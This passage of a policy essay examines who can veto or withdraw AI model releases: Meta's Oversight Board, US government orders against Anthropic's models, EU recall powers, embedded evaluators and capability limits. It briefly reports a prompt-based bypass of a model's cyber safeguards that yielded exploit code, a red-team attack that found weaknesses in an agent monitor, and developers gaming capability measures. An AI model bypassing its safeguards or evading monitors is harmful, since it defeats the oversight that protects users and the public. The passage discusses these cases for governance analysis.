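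The default outcome also favours Meta, whose original decision stands until the Board rules. The Board has up to 90 days to select a standard case and aims to decide it within another 90. By then, nearly everyone who was going to see a post may have seen it. An expedited review takes at most 30 days, but the Board needs Meta's request or consent to start one. The Board also relies largely on Meta for information, and Meta can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or legally risky. Anthropic's trustees face a similar limit on the information they can get.

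The charter has no provision for enforcing a ruling that Meta ignores. But Meta must state publicly what it has done about each decision, so the Board and the press would soon notice a refusal.

### Who pays and appoints the Board

If Meta paid the Board's members directly, it could threaten to stop after an unwelcome ruling, so in 2019 it set up a trust with $130 million. It later promised another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board's announcement of the second contribution, the money is irrevocable and can be used only to fund and run the Board. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and pays its members. Members' pay must not depend on how they decide cases.

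Meta kept more influence over appointments. It picked the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. Since then, the Board has nominated new members by majority vote, and the trustees have confirmed or rejected them. But Meta appoints the trustees, who also approve the Board's budget. The charter requires the trustees to be independent, and they may remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content. More recently, the co-chairs have begun to share in managing the budget and strategy, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

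Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Meta can rewrite its own obligations in the bylaws after consulting the Board and getting the trustees' consent, but it cannot remove an existing Board power unless two thirds of the Board members agree. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable protection for its role in the scaling policy.

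### How much of its advice Meta takes

The published compliance figures concern recommendations, and they are less impressive than they look because they count more than completed changes. The Board counted 317 recommendations from 2021 to its 2024 report and classed 74% of them as implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. The Oversight Board (2026) says it makes this assessment independently and requires Meta to prove implementation. Meta's own figure is 80% of 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, but according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), this includes any whose feasibility it has only agreed to explore.

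An appendix Meta published for the second half of 2025 gives a better idea of the pace. It lists 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and two would get no further updates. Recommendations that Meta finished earlier have presumably dropped off the list, so the overall share completed must be higher than 21 of 89.

Some of the changes are substantial and others are modest, but a percentage of recommendations gives them equal weight. Meta made a substantial change when it began labelling AI-generated content after the Board recommended it. It made a modest one when it began telling more users that a government report had led it to remove their posts. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the rate of such notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

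A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's orders and its recommendations. In June 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. A suspension would have been much more likely than the removal to cause a conflict with the Cambodian government.

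### The rule changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. It also planned to move the team that reviews American content from California to Texas. Michael McConnell, one of the Board's co-chairs, told Fortune (2025) that the changes looked like "buckling to political pressure", though he was speaking only for himself.

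Meta did not need the Board's consent for any of this. The changes also affected the Board's binding power, because the Board judges posts by Meta's own policies and values. If Meta permits a kind of post it used to ban, the Board has less ground for ordering such a post removed. A company that can rewrite the standard can therefore weaken a binding review while still obeying every ruling. The Board can still appeal to human rights standards and Meta's professed values, and it later criticised the new rules.

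Meta replaced the American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to each other's posts. Later in 2025 it asked the Board for advice on how to expand the system to other countries, and the Board agreed to give a non-binding opinion. Dawn reported in December 2025 that the Board, after five years of work, acknowledged some frustrations as well as successes.

### Funding and powers in 2026

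In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, was likely to cut it further in 2027 and 2028, and might end it after that. The Board's staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. Meta was trying to save money for its AI data centres, so the cuts may not have been punishment for the Board's criticism. But Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) pointed out that the news came after a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its content moderation.

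Meta agreed in May to fund the Oversight Board's operations through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, puts the extra funding at $13 million. In 2024, Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The trust may have had savings to draw on, but the Board will probably have to manage with less. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, adds that Meta will keep referring difficult cases and responding to recommendations. The announcement mentions no money for the years after 2028.

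The irrevocable trust has partly worked, since Meta cannot take its money back when it dislikes a ruling. But Meta doesn't have to pay again, and the Board's members know roughly when the money will run out. One option in the spring negotiations was for the trust to break with Meta and create a new body that would work for other platforms. A body funded by several companies would depend less on any one of them, but the companies would have to be willing to submit to it.

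While its budget shrank, the Board's powers grew slightly. It used to review only individual pieces of content, but in 2026 it began a pilot to review penalties against whole accounts as well. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* had described the plan in advance. In its first ruling on account bans, in June, the Board called for clear and consistent rules, according to Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026). The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists the ruling among its standard decisions, which bind Meta, but the call for better rules is only a recommendation.

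### Do companies give away only cheap decisions?

A sceptic could conclude that companies grant binding power only over decisions that matter little to them. Meta's arrangement mostly fits this. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but one post among billions is worth almost nothing to the company. The Board can only advise on Meta's rules and products, which affect the company's revenue and its relations with governments.

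The Board's most famous case is a partial counterexample. Facebook, as Meta was then called, suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and asked the Board to review the ban. The ruling would be binding, and Facebook would have seven days to carry it out (Fortune, 2021). Facebook therefore accepted a real risk of having to reinstate its most controversial user. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that it was indefinite, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

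So the stakes in a binding case can be high. But Facebook was going to anger many people whichever way the decision went, and it may have been glad to share the blame. A developer with a finished model, by contrast, nearly always wants to release it. The sceptic's claim is more accurate if it refers to decisions on which the company has no strong preference, some of which can be very important.

DeepMind's contract is harder to fit even into this version, because Google would certainly have wanted to control an AGI. It reportedly gave that control away when AGI seemed remote and the founders could still refuse to sell. When DeepMind later asked for immediate independence, Google refused. OpenAI's safety committee is a clearer exception, though OpenAI confirmed the committee's veto while it needed the attorneys general to accept its restructuring.

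Axon's decision on facial recognition shows that outsiders with no binding power can persuade a company to give up business. Axon had its own reasons to listen, since the technology was unreliable and unpopular, and a scandal could have hurt its camera sales. It may also have found the advice easier to accept because it could reverse the decision later without anyone's approval.

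## When can a government stop a release?

A government can stop a release without the developer's agreement if it has a law it can use. A shared veto requires the company to have accepted it at some point. Even California's agreement with OpenAI binds the nonprofit because the nonprofit signed it. A developer cannot rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite its own safety policy, or stop paying a regulator the way Meta could stop paying the Oversight Board. It can sue, lobby, or comply and negotiate.

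Courts and politics limit governments, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how well. In February, the Pentagon punished the company for refusing to drop two restrictions on military use of its models. In June, the Commerce Department forced its newest models offline, saying their safeguards were too weak.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's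 own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, the Miami Herald reported. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

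The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the right prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

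*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the conflicting accounts that officials and Anthropic gave of what happened next and how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter did not explain the concern in detail.

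Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, taking Fable offline kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake in the result. It also reported that researchers at the AI testing centre of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, agreed that its old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Safeguards can be very strong overall, however, and still have a flaw worth fixing.

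The order required a withdrawal, the last of the four points at which a veto can apply, and showed why a veto at that point is so disruptive. Anthropic said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their own software for tools that might be calling the models unnoticed. The order also affected internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

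### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. As legal grounds, it cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep exports from reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

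Neither fits well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns particular countries and uses, while the order covered every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

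It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users send prompts over the internet and get answers back, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

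For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology itself is released. The department's best argument that using a model releases its technology is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

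Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal theory at least plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might count if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he wrote before the letter became public, and the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer. Even under that theory, the government could justify a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

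The critics' legal argument seems stronger, but it made little difference in June. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls one week later. A company facing criminal penalties cannot sensibly keep a model online while it waits for a judge, so a government with doubtful legal authority can stop a release for weeks about as effectively as one with clear authority.

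### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

The department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline until the department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

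By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report from Lutnick's letter that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks itself, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these models and later ones. Anthropic added in its own account that it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide technical staff to help them.

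Anthropic made its repairs quickly, as we would expect from the earlier worked example of a veto that blocks a release until it is approved. When Sacks's "trusted partner" first raised the problem, the release did not need approval, and according to the government, Anthropic did not take the warning seriously enough. Anthropic would presumably say that the problem was minor.

Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* notes that his letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Because Anthropic cannot reliably predict when the department might take a model down, it is unlikely to release a major model over the government's objection, even though the letter did not give the department a formal right to approve each one.

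The government was able to delay OpenAI's next model without an order. On June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return, OpenAI said that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order signed on June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could offer their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI called the limited launch a "short-term step" and, according to Axios, said that such reviews were not sustainable. It could in theory have refused, but that probably didn't seem like much of an option two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline.

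Thomas and colleagues report that critics complained the administration was choosing "trusted" companies unfairly and without explanation. This problem differs from those that weaken company-run vetoes. The Commerce Department had plenty of power and was not paid by Anthropic, but outsiders could not tell what standard it was applying or whether it would apply the same one to everyone.

### The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions

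The earlier dispute was about how a customer could use a model, and the government wanted fewer restrictions rather than more. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model.

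In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and on surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

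On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and told him that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

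The Pentagon followed this with designations under two different statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a separate court, and the courts disagreed.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25, 2026) |
| Main reason | The government was retaliating against a critic and had no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models | Weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's job |
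| Practical effect | The broad ban on contractors was illegal, though the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers | The Pentagon may go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's behaviour undercut its case. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat, and his department kept negotiating a contract with the company afterwards. By the time of the ruling, the government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could secretly access models it had already delivered. The appeals court deferred far more to the Pentagon. Its majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

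Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

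The California court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government, in late March, within weeks of the suit. It did not issue its full ruling until August. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, reasoning that one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Anthropic had offered evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and most companies would have found it cheaper to give in.

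The dispute matters for shared vetoes even though it did not concern a release. Suppose Anthropic's Trust, or some future safety board, could block the delivery of a model to the military. A refusal would expose the company to the same penalties, and everyone involved would know that before the vote. The outside body would therefore face pressure from the state as well as from investors. The company could hardly ask the government for protection, since the government would be the customer it had refused.

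Real alarm about the bypass, combined with very little goodwill towards Anthropic, explains the June order at least as well as a wish to punish the company again. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, a different department acted on it this time, and the controls were gone in 18 days. However, Hegseth encouraged the punishment reading by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right about Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

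### The power to recall a model in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a power written for this purpose. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The law words this as a request, but a provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

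To decide whether to act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A scientific panel can also alert it to a suspected danger. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers adequate safeguards during these talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic reached a similar bargain with the Commerce Department in June, but it was made in private letters, and the department could reinterpret the terms later.

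The Act is less precise about when a recall is justified. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act requires only that a withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". A provider could challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which would have to interpret those words.

European law does not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model. Release is therefore the default, and the Commission would normally be acting on a model that people already use. Its enforcement powers over these models began only on August 2, 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission has had little time to use these powers and can take many steps before a recall, so it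 has probably not recalled a model yet. Fines and dialogue are also slow ways to respond to an emergency. If the Commission had received the Amazon report, Fable would probably have stayed online while officials and the company discussed it. That would have been the better outcome if Anthropic's account of the facts is right, but reckless if the administration's is.

### A licensing law for the United States

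Anthropic has not objected to government vetoes in principle. Days before the June letter, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. When Anthropic took Fable offline, it repeated that it wanted the government to have such a power, exercised through a transparent process based on technical facts. A company that expects to pass the tests may gain from rules that also bind its competitors. But a statutory veto is also the only kind that could answer the argument from competition, because it can hold back every developer in the country at once.

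A government's block on a release would not hold back developers elsewhere. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set the standards and the procedure. Three proposals, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would let an American regulator block models. The events of June suggest that under any such law the regulator would need to publish its threshold for acting, so that a developer could tell beforehand whether a narrow bypass was enough to trigger an order. The regulator would have to put its evidence in writing, and courts would need to be able to review an emergency order within days, since the June controls ended before a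 lawsuit could test them. The law would also need to cover internal use directly. In June the Commerce Department restricted it only on the basis of employees' nationality, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models inside the company.

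## What would an independent safety board with a veto look like?

No leading AI developer has given a clearly independent board the right to refuse a release. OpenAI's safety committee has that right, but it seems to share most of its members with the company's board. Anthropic has let outside evaluators into its offices, but they cannot stop a release. Several proposals would give outsiders more power, and they differ most in what an outsider could refuse.

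| Design | What the outsider can refuse | What follows a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent safety board | A release | The model stays inside the company |
| Compulsory private verifier | An approval that the law requires | Releasing the model would be illegal |
| Voluntary private verifier | A certificate | The developer can still release, with less protection from lawsuits |
| Embedded evaluator | Nothing | The evaluator can publish its objections |
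| Agreed capability limit | Nobody has this job yet | Unclear |

### Safety boards and licensed verifiers

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the basic choices in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). A company has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. Overseeing releases was only one of the jobs they considered; another was advising the directors. They described the options for each choice but did not recommend a single design.

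Events since 2023 have made some of the design choices easier. Axon's board had no power and OpenAI's committee apparently has no staff, so a new board would need binding authority and its own staff inside the company.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The arrangement is attractive because private firms can hire experts and change their tests faster than most government agencies can.

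A developer that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008. Hadfield and Clark would have the government check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that fell short. This should work well for frequent harms, but a lenient regulator could approve dangerous models for years and show good results until one caused a catastrophe.

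California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have made verification voluntary. The state's attorney general would have licensed private verifiers, and a developer with a verifier's certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A developer that was refused a certificate could still have gone ahead with a release, but at greater legal risk.

The reward is also controversial, because if a verifier wrongly approved a model, the people the model injured would bear part of the cost. Amodei opposes this kind of bargain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough.

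### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A tester who sees only the finished model cannot check those procedures. Apollo, which tests models for deception and wants to become an embedded evaluator, notes that late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

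In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but this overstates their power. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such agency behind them.

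The first evaluator Anthropic announced after the essay was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is paying Accenture and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

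METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, followed on October 15. Six of its employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio is also an evaluator and that Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic uses evaluators because it cannot publish safety information that would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

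METR's right to publish is new. The terms of an earlier review let Anthropic veto publication entirely, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic made no redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic now cannot block METR's conclusions, but it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

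This exception proved important. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But outsiders who disagree with METR can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust its judgement. A board with a veto would be better placed if it could read the unredacted version.

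Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

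METR has better protection against financial pressure. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, although it uses a large amount of free access to their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in six months, so it does not depend financially on Anthropic's goodwill. It has also criticised the company publicly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. The charge of capture therefore looks overstated, but Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it.

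OpenAI has moved in the same direction with shorter arrangements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Updates* also lists a test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and a three-week exercise in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The two found several new weaknesses. Their work was useful, but they had no power to keep an agent switched off until OpenAI fixed the weaknesses.

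### Is anyone expert enough to use a veto?

Embedded evaluators partly answer the objection that a board of part-time outsiders would know too little. The evaluators could examine the model, and the board could decide what to do about their findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Repeatable tests may be the harder requirement to meet. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature. She says companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. They do publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just better at the tests.

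If nobody can measure the risk well, the board's decisions will depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. A board that had to prove a model dangerous before blocking it would block almost none, while a board that required developers to prove their models safe might never approve a powerful one. For now, a board could require evidence on narrower questions that evaluators can answer, such as whether monitors were running during every test or whether a known way around a safeguard still works. These checks would miss some dangers, but they would have been relevant to both the Hugging Face incident and the dispute over Fable 5.

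### Agreed limits on capability

A veto over one company leaves its rivals free to go ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore outlines a law for all frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human involvement, and slow the most advanced development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that its effort to lead by example encourages other companies to race.

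On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. They argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

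Their suggested measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten, its loss is about 2.3 and its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If it improves to one in eight, its loss falls to about 2.1 and its perplexity to 8. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

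A developer can measure loss before the rest of the training, and it helps forecast how capable the model will be. A limit on loss could therefore apply at the first of the four points for a veto, before the dangerous capability exists. But the limit would need a common test, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into pieces.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published his company's figures. The first of his three objections is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Anthropic calculated the capability scores in the table, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

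| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

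Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. A company could easily change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Companies usually want high scores on AI tests, but a company trying to stay under a limit would want its model to look less capable.

The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore push developers towards a riskier method.

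These objections defeat a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested using loss alongside other measurements. Kaplan wants to add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two scientists seem to agree on more than the headlines suggest. Someone still has to choose the measures and set a limit for each, and a developer will find it much easier to endorse the principle than a specific limit that delays its own next model.

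### Who would decide that a limit had been reached?

Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where it should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Under Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the company also judged whether it had met that condition, the promise would have the same weakness as Anthropic's old commitment to pause.

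Anthropic and METR have already had a disagreement of this kind. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

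Anthropic's scaling policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both sides could have been honest. When an estimate is this close to a limit and the evidence is this uncertain, whoever makes the final judgement effectively sets the limit.

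The developer should not make that judgement. Evaluators with full access could publish an estimate and a range, and a board could treat the limit as reached once the range included it. Under that rule, the July models would probably have triggered the warning. The rule would sometimes stop a company too early, but it would also give the company a reason to produce better evidence, because a narrower range would be less likely to include the limit.

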